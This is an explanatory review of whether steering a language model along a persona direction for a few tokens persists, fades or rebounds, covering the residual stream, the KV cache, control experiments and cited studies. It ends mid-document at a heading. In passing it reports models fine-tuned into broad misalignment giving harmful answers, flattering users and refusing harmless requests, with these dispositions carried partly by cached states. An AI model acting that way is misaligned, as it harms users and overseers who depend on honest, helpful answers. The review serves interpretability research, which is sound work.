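# Does a temporary push along a persona direction last? Persistence, fading and rebound in steered language models

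## What are persona directions, and what does it mean to steer one partway through a text?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one to add. The result usually reads as though a particular character were speaking, such as a patient tutor, a sarcastic forum poster, or the polite helper behind most chatbots. Researchers call this character a persona. They can change it without changing the prompt by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes on its way to the next token, a technique called steering.

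In most studies, steering continues for as long as the model writes. There is much less evidence about what happens when it is applied to one passage and then stopped. The new persona might last, it might fade, or the text might rebound past the original persona toward the opposite of the new one.

### How a transformer writes, and what it stores

The models in these studies are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

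h → h + attention(h), and then h → h + MLP(h)

This running vector is the *residual stream*. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described it on the Transformer Circuits Thread as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. The stream after any layer equals the token's initial vector plus the sum of all the updates so far (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So a vector added at layer 20 is part of the input to every later layer.

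At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's residual stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Keys and values are linear projections of the layer's hidden state, written W_K·h and W_V·h in *InfoFlow KV* (2026). Those of past tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. A cached key-value pair can contribute to the attention output at every later step, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out.

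Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the output of layer 20 while the model processes token 50, and adds nothing at token 51. Token 50's keys and values above layer 20 are computed from the altered stream, and they stay in the cache. Token 51 starts from its own unaltered vector, so the earlier steering can affect it only through the altered cache entries (the stored-state route) or through the words the model generated while steered (the text route).

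### Why the model has a speaker to represent

Before a language model becomes a chatbot, it is pre-trained to predict the next token in books, news articles, code and forum threads by many authors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting this text well requires modelling whoever produces it. Its example is a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and on what Linda doesn't know. Predicting a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum also requires modelling the people speaking. If two authors would finish a sentence differently, a model that can use the preceding text to tell which of them is writing will make fewer errors.

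"Infer" here means only that the activations carry more information about the kind of speaker as the context grows. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports a test of this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes predicted, from the question alone, whether the model's answer would be truthful. They did no better than guessing on the opening instruction, which was the same for every question, but improved as more of the question came in and did best at its end. The paper also considers another explanation, that the probes only detect topics on which the model happens to be reliable.

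Post-training then makes one character, the helpful Assistant, the default. Marks and colleagues describe this as selecting and refining a character the model could already simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. The team extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from successive snapshots of the model OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and directions from pre-training snapshots still steered the finished chat model. Humour was the slowest to develop and had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

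Any prompt has a *prompt-implied persona*, the character the model would voice from the prompt alone. This is the Assistant for an ordinary question to a chatbot, but a different character for a prompt like "continue this ransom note".

### Building a persona direction

A *persona direction* is a vector in activation space whose presence goes with a character or trait. The standard recipe comes from the Persona Vectors paper by Chen and colleagues (2025), which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents for general readers. They worked with two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concentrated on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a propensity to make things up. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, restate the pipeline in detail. For "evil" it goes like this:

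1. From the trait's name and a short description, an automated pipeline writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for evil behaviour and the other suppresses it. A further 20 questions give the trait a chance to show.
2. The model answers every question under every prompt, which makes 200 responses.
3. A second model acts as judge and throws out the failures. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version it scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and a response has to pass on both.
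4. The researchers record the residual stream at a chosen layer for each response token, and average over the tokens and then over the responses in each group.
5. They subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(trait-showing responses) − mean(trait-suppressing responses)

Both groups answer the same questions, so most of the subject matter cancels out. The remainder reflects systematic differences between the groups, which should be mainly the trait but can include features that tend to accompany it, such as a typical vocabulary.

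Researchers use the direction both for measuring and for intervening. To measure, they compute the *projection*, the length of an activation's component along the direction:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

To intervene, they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes against the trait. Consider a toy example in which the residual stream has only two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) for responses that show the trait and (1, 1) for the others, then v = (2, 0), with length 2. An activation of (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5 onto v. Steering with α = 1.5 changes it to (5.5, 4), with a projection of 5.5. The second number, which stands for everything unrelated to the trait, stays the same. In general, steering raises the projection by α‖v‖ at the layer where it is applied, but the effect on later layers has to be measured.

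Steering also requires choosing a layer and a scale. Izawa and colleagues used the layers Chen and colleagues recommended, layer 20 for most traits in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. The same α can be a relatively larger push in one model than in another, because residual streams differ in overall size. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore divide v by its length and multiply it by the typical length of the activations at that layer, so their coefficient is a fraction of the typical activation length.

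There is good evidence that persona directions affect a model's behavior. Adding the evil vector makes the model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector makes it flatter the user. Anthropic also reports that, across system prompts ranging from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, the projection onto the trait's vector before the response began predicted the persona the model then adopted.

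The projection may not reliably show which persona is active at a given moment, though. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, built directions for eight "reasoning personas", such as a planner and a verifier, and tracked the projections at every generation step. For each paragraph, they checked whether the highest projections matched the persona that another model assigned to the text. On two of four models, the projections matched less well than a baseline that ignored the activations and ranked the personas by how often they occurred. The labels may partly explain this, since one paragraph can contain both planning and verifying, and these personas are closer to phases of work than to characters. Still, a shift in projection is weaker evidence of a change in persona when the text doesn't change with it.

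If an experimenter steers too strongly, the model's text becomes incoherent, and the experiment then measures how the model continues incoherent text. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence declined sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so the damage may not show up on a standard benchmark.

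### The Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues' method yields one direction per trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how whole characters are positioned relative to one another and to the default Assistant. They drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Combining these prompts with a shared list of 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role in each of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). A judge model sorted the responses into full, partial and no role-play. If a role had at least ten full or ten partial role-play responses, the researchers computed a role vector for that group by averaging the residual stream over all response tokens, usually at the middle layer. A role could therefore have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play.

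They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of the reviewer and consultant end, but somewhere in the middle on the other components.

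The axis itself is again a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean(default Assistant responses) − mean(role vectors with full role-play)

The default responses came from the same 240 questions, under neutral instructions or none. This vector points towards the Assistant, so steering away from it means a negative α. When Lu and colleagues did that to Qwen under a prompt that cast it as an economist, the model stopped naming Alibaba as its maker and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. (They also used the axis to follow drift in long conversations and to limit it by capping the activations.)

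The axis measures distance from the default Assistant but doesn't identify which character has replaced it. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen tended to invent human biographies, whereas Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman identities. Producing a particular character requires that character's own direction, such as its role vector minus the default Assistant's mean. Persona is also only part of what an activation represents. In ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, and Lu and colleagues suspect the rest reflects content and syntax. A raw projection at a single token is therefore hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

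### Why continuous steering leaves the question open

Lu and colleagues steered at every token position. Izawa and colleagues steered all response tokens, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues added their vector throughout decoding, while the model writes. Repeated intervention is common in steering work, according to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026). These persona experiments show that the directions work, but none of them stops steering partway through a text. Every token they measure has received the vector directly, along with any effect left over from earlier tokens, so the two contributions can't be separated.

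Herrmann and colleagues came closer to testing whether a temporary push lasts. They steered only selected paragraphs of a model's reasoning, each towards or away from one persona. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose on three models (from 44.4% to 48.8% in the best case) and fell on the fourth from 53.0% to 38.5%. So steering a few paragraphs can change the model's final answer. But accuracy doesn't show whether a persona such as the planner still influenced the text two paragraphs later.

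### Push, release and the three outcomes

A *push* is steering over a limited span of tokens, and the *release* is the point at which it stops. To judge what follows, one needs a *matched unsteered run*: generation from the same prompt without the push, read at the same token position. At position t the shift is

Δ(t) = s_pushed(t) − s_unsteered(t)

and one can make the same comparison with a judge's rating of the text in place of the projection. The comparison takes care of the prompt-implied persona. If the user had asked for a pirate, the unsteered run would talk like one too, and a "matey" after the release would prove nothing.

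Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, and we push the model along a pirate direction for the first 20 tokens of its answer, then release it. Pirate is a fair test, at least in Qwen, where Lu and colleagues found it among the roles least like the Assistant. The numbers here are invented. Without steering, the model explains the job in plain English, and its pirate projection is about 1. During the push, the projection is 7 and the answer begins, "Arr, fill yer kettle with vinegar an' water, matey."

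*Persistence* means that the projection or the behaviour stays shifted relative to the unsteered run. For example, a hundred tokens later the model is still writing "swab her out thrice, ye landlubber", and the projection is 4, so Δ is 3. The shift may shrink, as long as it does not keep shrinking towards zero.

*Washing out* means that the shift shrinks towards zero. For example, the first sentence after the release has a stray "ye" in it, the next reads "Rinse the kettle with fresh water", and the projection is soon back at 1.

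*Rebound* means that the projection or the behaviour moves past its unsteered level, in the direction opposite to the push. For example, the model writes "Kindly rinse the appliance thoroughly prior to any further use", which is stiffer than anything in the unsteered answer, and the projection falls to 0.2, so Δ is −0.8. If the model apologises for the pirate talk and then gives the same plain instructions as the unsteered run, with the projection back at 1, the push has washed out rather than rebounded, even if the change is abrupt.

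## How can an experiment tell whether a push lasted, faded or reversed?

To measure a shift after the release, an experimenter needs one steered run and several runs to compare it with. A push-and-release experiment goes like this:

1. The model writes normally up to token t, and the experimenter saves the KV cache at that point.
2. Several continuations start from the saved cache. In one, the experimenter adds the persona direction at each of the next k tokens. Another gets no vector and serves as the matched unsteered run. The rest get random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and the same tokens.
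3. After k tokens the steering stops, and every continuation runs on freely.
4. In windows at growing distances from the release, say tokens 1–10, 11–50 and 51–200, the experimenter records the projection and a judge's rating of the text, then subtracts the unsteered run's values for the same window.
5. The experimenter repeats all this over many prompts and averages.

The release is easy to misplace by one token. A transformer's output at one position determines the next token, so the last steered position still determines the token after it, even though that token's own position receives no vector. In an extreme case from *One Token Can Be Enough*, steering only the last token of a prompt about drug synthesis led the model to open its answer with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. The push produced that opening token even though none of the answer's tokens received the vector.

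The sampling rule also matters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so any difference between two outputs had to come from the steering. A run at strength zero served as the control and also showed whether the software alone was changing the responses. But greedy decoding gives only one continuation per prompt. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny push can send the steered and unsteered texts off on different subjects for reasons unrelated to persona. Averaging over many sampled continuations reduces the effect of these chance differences. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, drew 20 per prompt and computed error bars by resampling whole prompts, because completions of the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

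Even well-matched runs are matched only by token position. A hundred tokens after the push ends, the steered answer may still be explaining how to rinse the kettle while the unsteered one is explaining how to dry it. This is another reason to use many prompts.

### What the random directions are for

Adding a large vector in any direction disturbs the model. If the text after the release differs from the text of the unsteered run, the cause may be the persona direction or just the disturbance. Steering with a random vector of equal length helps to tell which.

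In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a similar small experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. He measured doubt by checking whether the first sentence of the next paragraph contained a marker such as "Wait" or "Let me verify". At a single paragraph break, he added a vector intended to cause doubt, then let the model write 60 more tokens. Doubt followed in 35.1% of continuations, against 8.8% with no vector and 6.5% with a random one. At breaks where the model had originally written "Wait" next, a vector intended to make it continue the solution lowered doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector lowered it only to 94.1%. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control vectors suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer show that the effect depended on the direction. The comparison is the right one, but doubting is a habit of reasoning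 rather than a persona, and a single measurement of the next paragraph can't show how the effect decays over time.

Using only one random direction as a control is risky, because it can push the result either way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Qwen to change words from present to past tense and Llama to translate words from English to Spanish. They scored each vector on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the gain from copying in the activations of a correctly prompted run at every remaining layer. A random vector the same length as the steering vector scored 0.175 in Qwen and −0.316 in Llama, and neither confidence interval included zero. In Qwen, a steering vector made for a different task scored 0.665, higher than the intended vector's 0.544, so beating a random vector doesn't show that a direction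 is the only one that works. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeated its analysis with five random draws and found that the main pattern held across them.

Length may also be the wrong thing to match, since a random vector can disrupt the output less than a persona direction of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore used two further controls. One was a direction built from training examples with shuffled labels. The other was a set of random directions matched to the real ones by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. Across 109 settings, the real directions had an average effect of 0.124, while all three kinds of control stayed near zero. The study tested whether steering works at all, but not what remains after it stops.

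The random-push control matters most for rebound. Suppose the model apologises and turns stiffly formal after a pirate push. If random pushes also produce garbled sentences followed by stiff formality, the rebound is a reaction to the garbled sentences and has little to do with the pirate persona.

### Separating the text from the stored states

If the shift outlasts the push, it could have persisted by the stored-state route, the text route or both. *One Token Can Be Enough* names both routes and acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish them.

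A two-by-two test can. It crosses the words in the context (written under the push, or taken from the unsteered run) with the stored states (edited by the push, or computed clean). This takes four kinds of run:

- **Pushed text, edited states:** the ordinary steered run, continued after the release.
- **Pushed text, clean states:** the experimenter discards the cache entries from the push, feeds the same words back to the model without steering, and lets it continue.
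- **Baseline text, edited states:** the experimenter feeds in the words of the unsteered run while adding the vector at the same k tokens, then stops and lets the model continue.
- **Baseline text, clean states:** the matched unsteered run.

Teacher forcing means feeding a model fixed words instead of its own choices. In the run with baseline text and edited states, it must also cover the word right after the last steered position, because the push would otherwise affect which word appears there. Copying the cache from the pushed run would not separate the vector's effect from the text's, because the cached keys and values depend on the pirate words as well as the added vector.

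Here is an invented example. Fifty tokens after the release, the average shift in the pirate projection is:

| | Edited states | Clean states |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed text | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Baseline text | 0.2 | 0 |

The pushed text contributes 1.7 by itself and the edited states contribute 0.2 by themselves. Together they would make 1.9 if they simply added up. The actual figure is 2.0, so the remainder is interaction:

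2.0 − 1.7 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.1

In this example, the text accounts for most of the persistence. Edited states add slightly more when the text is already piratical (0.3) than when it is plain (0.2), but this interaction of 0.1 could easily be noise. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.1 and their errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 0.2, because it combines all four. The text contribution of 1.7 combines only two averages, so its standard error is about 0.14, and noise is very unlikely to explain it.

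If baseline text with edited states gave 1.6 instead of 0.2, either route alone would produce nearly the whole shift, and the interaction would be −1.3. The routes could also pull in opposite directions. If the text contributed +0.8, the states −0.8 and the interaction nothing, the ordinary steered run would show a shift of zero. Its curve would look the same whether the push had faded or persistence through the text was cancelling a rebound through the stored states.

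The test identifies what the push left behind at the release, but the model writes freely after that. Edited states might make "Arr" more likely as the next word, and the new text could then sustain the persona without help from the cache. The shift at 50 tokens would still count as the contribution of the edited states, because they started it. To measure the states' own effect on later tokens, the experimenter has to hold the later text fixed too. Vitenko did this by replaying steered answers token for token with and without the steering, and Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, did it for the generation step right after a brief pulse.

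The published experiment closest to the two-by-two test is Loos and Eberle's cache swap. They fine-tuned three models on twelve narrow tasks, then had the original model generate over the fine-tuned model's KV cache, and the fine-tuned model over the original's. The first swap shows whether the stored states are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and the second shows whether the fine-tuned model relies on them. The two swaps mostly gave consistent results. Replying in German, refusing harmless requests and flattering the user about geography moved with the cache, while skills such as extracting data records stayed with the weights.

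One of the behaviours, broad misalignment, comes close to a persona. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice can start giving harmful answers on other subjects. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B did this in 7.2% of responses, and the original model never did. When the original model generated text using the fine-tuned model's stored states for the prompt and the answer, the rate was 4.8%. Stored states can therefore carry something like a bad character. But fine-tuning alters the states of every token, including those in the system prompt, while a push alters only a few, so this result doesn't predict how much effect would remain after a push.

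For dispositions such as misalignment and sycophancy, the result of the swap changed substantially depending on whether it included the last token of the prompt, so a two-by-two test should specify which positions have edited states. The swap also worked on Qwen3.5-4B, where 24 of the 32 attention layers keep a fixed-size recurrent state instead of a growing cache. Those layers have no separate entries to discard, so the experimenter has to restore the state saved before the push and recompute from there.

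### Misreadings

Including steered tokens in an average can make a push seem to last when it didn't. In the kettle answer, the pirate projection was 7 during a 20-token push and 1 without it. Even if the push had no after-effect, an average over the first 100 tokens would show a shift of (20 × 6) / 100 = 1.2, which looks like modest persistence. A judge who reads the whole answer can make the same error, because "Arr, fill yer kettle" is at the top. The judge should rate only the text after the release, without knowing which run it came from. *One Token Can Be Enough* avoids the problem in one of its tasks by steering at the start of a maths answer and having the judge check only the format of the final line, ignoring any earlier use of the same phrase.

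At a steered token, the projection onto the persona direction is higher because the experimenter added the vector there, and it would be higher even if the vector had no effect on the model's later computation. Measuring a few layers later doesn't solve the problem, since the vector can remain in the residual stream.

Shih and colleagues tested whether a model converts a steering vector into changes of its own as the vector passes through the layers. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, which left any other changes in place. For all fourteen steering directions they tried, in two models, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network, from about block 22 in Qwen and block 18 in Llama. The behaviour therefore still depended on the vector itself through most of the layers. These were word tasks, and a persona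 vector may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to distrust any projection taken during a push.

Tokens after the release are safer to measure because they receive no steering vector. But attention still mixes in the values of steered tokens, which include W_V·αv. If some of that ends up along the persona direction, the projection stays high whether or not the model is speaking in character. The protocol therefore records judged behaviour alongside the projection.

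The judge in *One Token Can Be Enough* gave each response either the target label or "OTHERS", and it labeled unintelligible text "OTHERS". That is reasonable for testing whether steering succeeded. But a study of persistence that used the same labels would count both a fluent answer without the persona and a string of nonsense as evidence that the persona had faded.

Incoherent output is fairly common in these experiments. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones averaged about 88. Loos and Eberle found that one of their cache swaps caused repetition loops in 17% to 41% of completions, and they reported these loops separately from the behaviour rate.

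Suppose that, at some distance from the push, 50 of 100 pushed runs are still piratical, 10 are plain and 40 are gibberish. A yes-or-no judge would put persistence at 50%. Among the coherent runs it is 83%, but that figure has its own bias, since the runs that stayed coherent may be the ones the push affected least. Reporting all three shares is better. If most runs are gibberish, the push was too strong and the experimenter should repeat the test with a weaker one.

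Personas can drift without any steering, and this drift could be mistaken for rebound. Lu and colleagues tracked the main role component, on which higher values are closer to the default Assistant, through long unsteered conversations. It often fell in therapy and philosophy conversations, sometimes began low and then rose in writing conversations, and was mostly stable in coding conversations.

Comparing the steered run with an unsteered run at the same position separates the effect of the push from drift that would have happened anyway. Suppose someone pushes the model towards the Assistant in the middle of a philosophy conversation, then stops, and two hundred tokens later the projection is lower than it was before the push. The unsteered conversation would have drifted down as well, and if it reached the same value, the push has faded, not reversed. Comparing the steered run only with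 its own earlier level would make this drift look like a rebound. It could also make drift in the direction of the push look like persistence.

An experimenter also can't use a baseline from another model, because models drift at different rates. *ContextEcho* (2026) looked for persona drift in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of its 23 models. Some drifted almost at once, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly moved. Lu and colleagues found that personas stayed stable in coding sessions, but the *ContextEcho* sessions were much longer and involved agents working through many steps, which may explain the disagreement.

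### Features persist without a push

Comparing with the matched unsteered run removes drift, but a projection that stays raised may still not mean that the steering had a long-lasting effect. Suppose the pirate projection drops quickly after the release, then levels off, and is still raised 200 tokens later. A model that came to talk like a pirate without steering might show the same curve.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long such signals last when nobody intervenes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a subject or a phrase. For each one, the researchers found the tokens where it was active and measured the projection onto its direction τ tokens later:

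R(τ) = (mean projection τ tokens after activation − overall mean) / (mean projection at activation − overall mean)

If a feature's projection averages 1 overall, 5 where the feature is active and 2 64 tokens later, then R(64) = (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. R would be 1 if the projection had kept all of its rise and 0 if it had returned to its overall average.

They ran this on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with documents from a large text collection. As a control, they built artificial documents by combining sentences from different sources, so that each sentence made sense but was unrelated to the others. They then fitted a power law, in which R(τ) falls in proportion to τ^(−β). The exponent β was about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the artificial ones.

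A signal that decays as a power law loses the same fraction of its strength each time the distance doubles. With β = 0.32, it keeps about 80% per doubling, so at 64 tokens it has roughly a quarter of its value at one token. With β around 0.9, it keeps a little over half per doubling, which leaves 2 to 3% at 64 tokens. In natural text, typical persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance in the study, while in shuffled text it reached about zero well before that.

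In the shuffled text, the earlier sentences remained in the context, so the model could attend to their stored keys and values, but the signal still faded once the text moved on to other things. This is consistent with much of the lasting signal in natural documents coming from the text staying on its subject and activating the feature again. It isn't proof, because a model may well have learned to ignore an unrelated sentence, and none of these states contained an artificially large vector.

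Features also differ greatly in how long they stay active. When Luo and colleagues trained a version of the autoencoder that learns a timescale for each feature, most features were fast and tied to particular strings, such as the word "function" in computer code. A small group were slow and followed whole passages. Most of the slow examples they list are topics like cosmology, but one responds to self-acceptance and emotional support in stories of personal growth, which is closer to a manner of speaking. They didn't measure persona directions. A persona is probably slow too, since characters usually keep their voice for more than a sentence, but this needs checking for each direction and model.

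The run with pushed text and clean states gives the baseline for how pirate talk fades naturally, because it has the same "Arr" and "matey" in its context but no trace of the added vector in its cache. The matched unsteered run can't supply this baseline because it contains no pirate talk. If the clean-state run's projection falls along the same curve as the ordinary steered run's, the push's effect lasted exactly as long as the text alone would have sustained it.

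## How much of the push survives in the model's stored states when the text is held fixed?

The ordinary steered run and the run with pushed text and clean states contain the same words, so any difference in their behavior after the release must come from the keys and values that the model cached during the push. Several experiments have measured how much such entries matter, though none used a persona direction. Their results range from almost no effect to an edit at one token that redirects the next step of a computation.

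### How an edit at one token reaches later ones

When an experimenter adds αv to one token's residual stream at the output of layer 20, that token's key and value at layer 21 become:

key = W_K · norm(h + αv)

value = W_V · norm(h + αv)

Here "norm" is a rescaling that most current transformers apply before each attention step to give every token's vector roughly the same length. When a later token attends to the edited token with weight w, its attention output includes w times the altered value. The altered key can also raise or lower w.

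The edit can then spread indirectly. The later token's residual stream contains a little of the edit, so its keys and values from layer 22 upwards do too, and tokens after it can pick up the edit from those. Each such step moves the edit up at least one layer, so an edit made near the top of the network can spread through only a few steps.

Rescaling limits how much of a strong push can remain in the stored states. If the added vector is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the vector and the original content each have 71% of the standard length after rescaling. Doubling the added vector's length raises its figure to only 89% and lowers the original content's to 45%. Beyond a certain strength, pushing harder mostly erases the token's other stored information.

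Attention weights also sum to one, so attention to other tokens leaves less for the edited ones. In the kettle example, the prompt is 30 tokens long and the push covers the next 20. If every token got equal attention, the edited tokens would receive 20/50 = 40% of it at the release, 20/250 = 8% two hundred tokens later, and about 2% after a thousand. Real attention is far from equal, so these shares are only a rough guide.

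### Replaying the same words with and without the edits

The largest fixed-text test comes from Vitenko. His method, VERS, adds a vector at paragraph breaks to make Qwen3-1.7B continue a solution instead of stopping to express doubt about it. The vector is added at layer 20 of 28 and has the same norm as the residual stream there, so the push is strong, but it is applied at few tokens. Vitenko took 789 answers that the model had written under this steering, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran the model over the same text twice, once with the vector added at the original breaks and once without it. For each token, he compared the probabilities from the two passes.

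About 1% of the tokens came right after a steered break. The vector acts directly on the prediction of these tokens, and it changed their probability by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median probability ratio between the passes was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 of the 1.9 million ratios exceeded 10.

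This corresponds to comparing edited and clean states on pushed text in the two-by-two test. Answers averaged about 2,400 tokens, so at a 1% edit rate, each upper layer's cache held about 24 altered entries by the end of an average answer. These entries barely changed the probability of the words that followed.

The test is less decisive than it appears from these numbers. In a worked maths solution, the preceding text nearly determines many of the tokens. After "7 × 8 =" the model will give "56" almost all the probability with or without an edit, so the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the cache contains. Expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", would mainly come at the start of a paragraph, and those are the only tokens that the vector affects directly in the steered pass. This comparison therefore couldn't show whether the cached edits alone made "Wait" less likely at the next paragraph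 break.

A persona could also make many words slightly more likely. If each of 100 words became 5% more likely, the whole passage would become about 130 times as likely, but every ratio would still be well within the range 0.8 to 1.2. The median of 1.00 counts against such an increase on typical tokens. But typical tokens in a maths solution are the ones whose probabilities can change least, and a chatty answer about kettles leaves the model more choice of words.

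Vitenko had also checked whether the edits build up over a long answer. On 120 questions he steered at every paragraph break and counted the paragraphs whose first sentence expressed doubt:

| Position in the answer | No steering | Steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

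Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, so there was no sign that the accumulating edits were damaging the text. This result provides little evidence about persistence because the steering never stopped. The steering had also removed all detectable doubt from the first five paragraphs, so any later build-up of the intended effect would have been undetectable.

Morise looked at the token right after the push. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and vectors meant to make it ask a particular type of question about a debate topic, such as how to implement a policy. With the text fixed, Morise added a vector at layer 16 for one token. Morise then measured the divergence between the pattern of active sparse-autoencoder features and the pattern typical of such questions, meaning how easily the two could be told apart. On the steered token, this divergence varied smoothly with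 the vector's strength, at layer 16 and at four later layers.

One token later, the curve for layer 16 looked almost the same, but the measurement averages over the last four tokens, and one of them still contained the vector. Morise attributes the resemblance to this overlap and concludes that little of the push carries over and that continuous steering needs repeated intervention.

This is weak evidence about the cache. The autoencoder reads the stream at the output of layer 16. If the vector was also added there, it could change keys and values only from layer 17 upwards, and those can't affect a later token's stream at the output of layer 16. The measured carry-over would then be zero even if the upper layers carried a great deal. Testing this would require measuring the next token at layer 20 or above.

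Morise also replaced the prepared word with the one the model chose under steering. This barely changed the curve at the next token, so changing one word had little effect on the measured state either.

### When an edit to a single token changes what follows

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edited the cache directly. They built pairs of prompts with worked examples, in which one prompt spelled out the reasoning and the other gave only the final answers. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences. Then they let a model process a new prompt normally and changed the cached entries of one token at its end, at every layer:

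K* = K + c_K · S_K

V* = V + c_V · S_V

S_K and S_V are the average differences, and c_K and c_V set the strengths. After this single edit, the model wrote its answer with no further intervention.

On average, answers from six models became 1.8 to 4 times as long. Llama-3.1-8B's answers went from 156 tokens to 297, while adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt brought them only to 175. The method could also set the style of reasoning. Belitsky and colleagues made a vector for each of five styles and tested them on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. The intended style appeared in 95% of answers for numbered steps, 95% for if-then chains and 90% for analogies, but in only 35% and 15% for two rarer formats. A general disturbance of the cache wouldn't explain why different vectors gave different styles.

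This setup is close to the run with baseline text and edited states. The prompt contains the same words with and without the edit, apart from a neutral token such as a line break that the method appends, so any change in style must start in the cache. But the cache may not be what sustains it. The analogy answers all opened with "Just like", and a model that has written those words will probably continue the analogy unaided. Because the answers weren't held fixed, the results don't show how much the edited entries still contributed at the fiftieth token. The results are more relevant to persona than the doubt experiments because they concern a manner of writing, although very different personas can all reason in numbered steps.

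Shih and colleagues found that an edit had a large effect even when the text stayed fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a bookkeeping task in which the model reads a series of moves and writes down the current position after each one. Part of the position is one bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep updating it.

The researchers fed the model a correct record up to some point. At the token that stated the current bit, they shifted a small part of the residual stream at layer 12 towards its average for the opposite bit, leaving the written token unchanged. The model then computed the next bit from the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same kind. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 93% and 94%.

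When the researchers kept the edited bit and swapped the next move for a different one, the prediction usually changed to the result of the new move, so the edit didn't just push the model towards a fixed answer. Under the first set of rules, blocking one attention link at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. Under the second set, the effect was spread over several links, and no single component accounted for more than 24% of it.

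In a further test, the model wrote the record itself. Under the second set of rules, it followed the edited branch in about 86% of cases at each of the next three positions. By then the edit could also act through the text, because the model had written down a position computed from the edited bit and continued from it. A stored edit that matters for only one step can still have a lasting effect if that step adds something to the text. However, tracking a bit is very different from maintaining a persona, and the researchers had trained the model to look up exactly the token they edited.

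Some evidence suggests that stored edits can also do damage. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang et al., 2026), as cited by Vitenko, reports that editing the state at every token makes the output incoherent after a few turns of dialogue. The cached edits could cause this, but so could the text, since a model that reads its own garbled sentences tends to write more of them. Measuring how much of the damage comes from the cache requires a comparison on fixed text.

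### How fast the trace of a prompt fades

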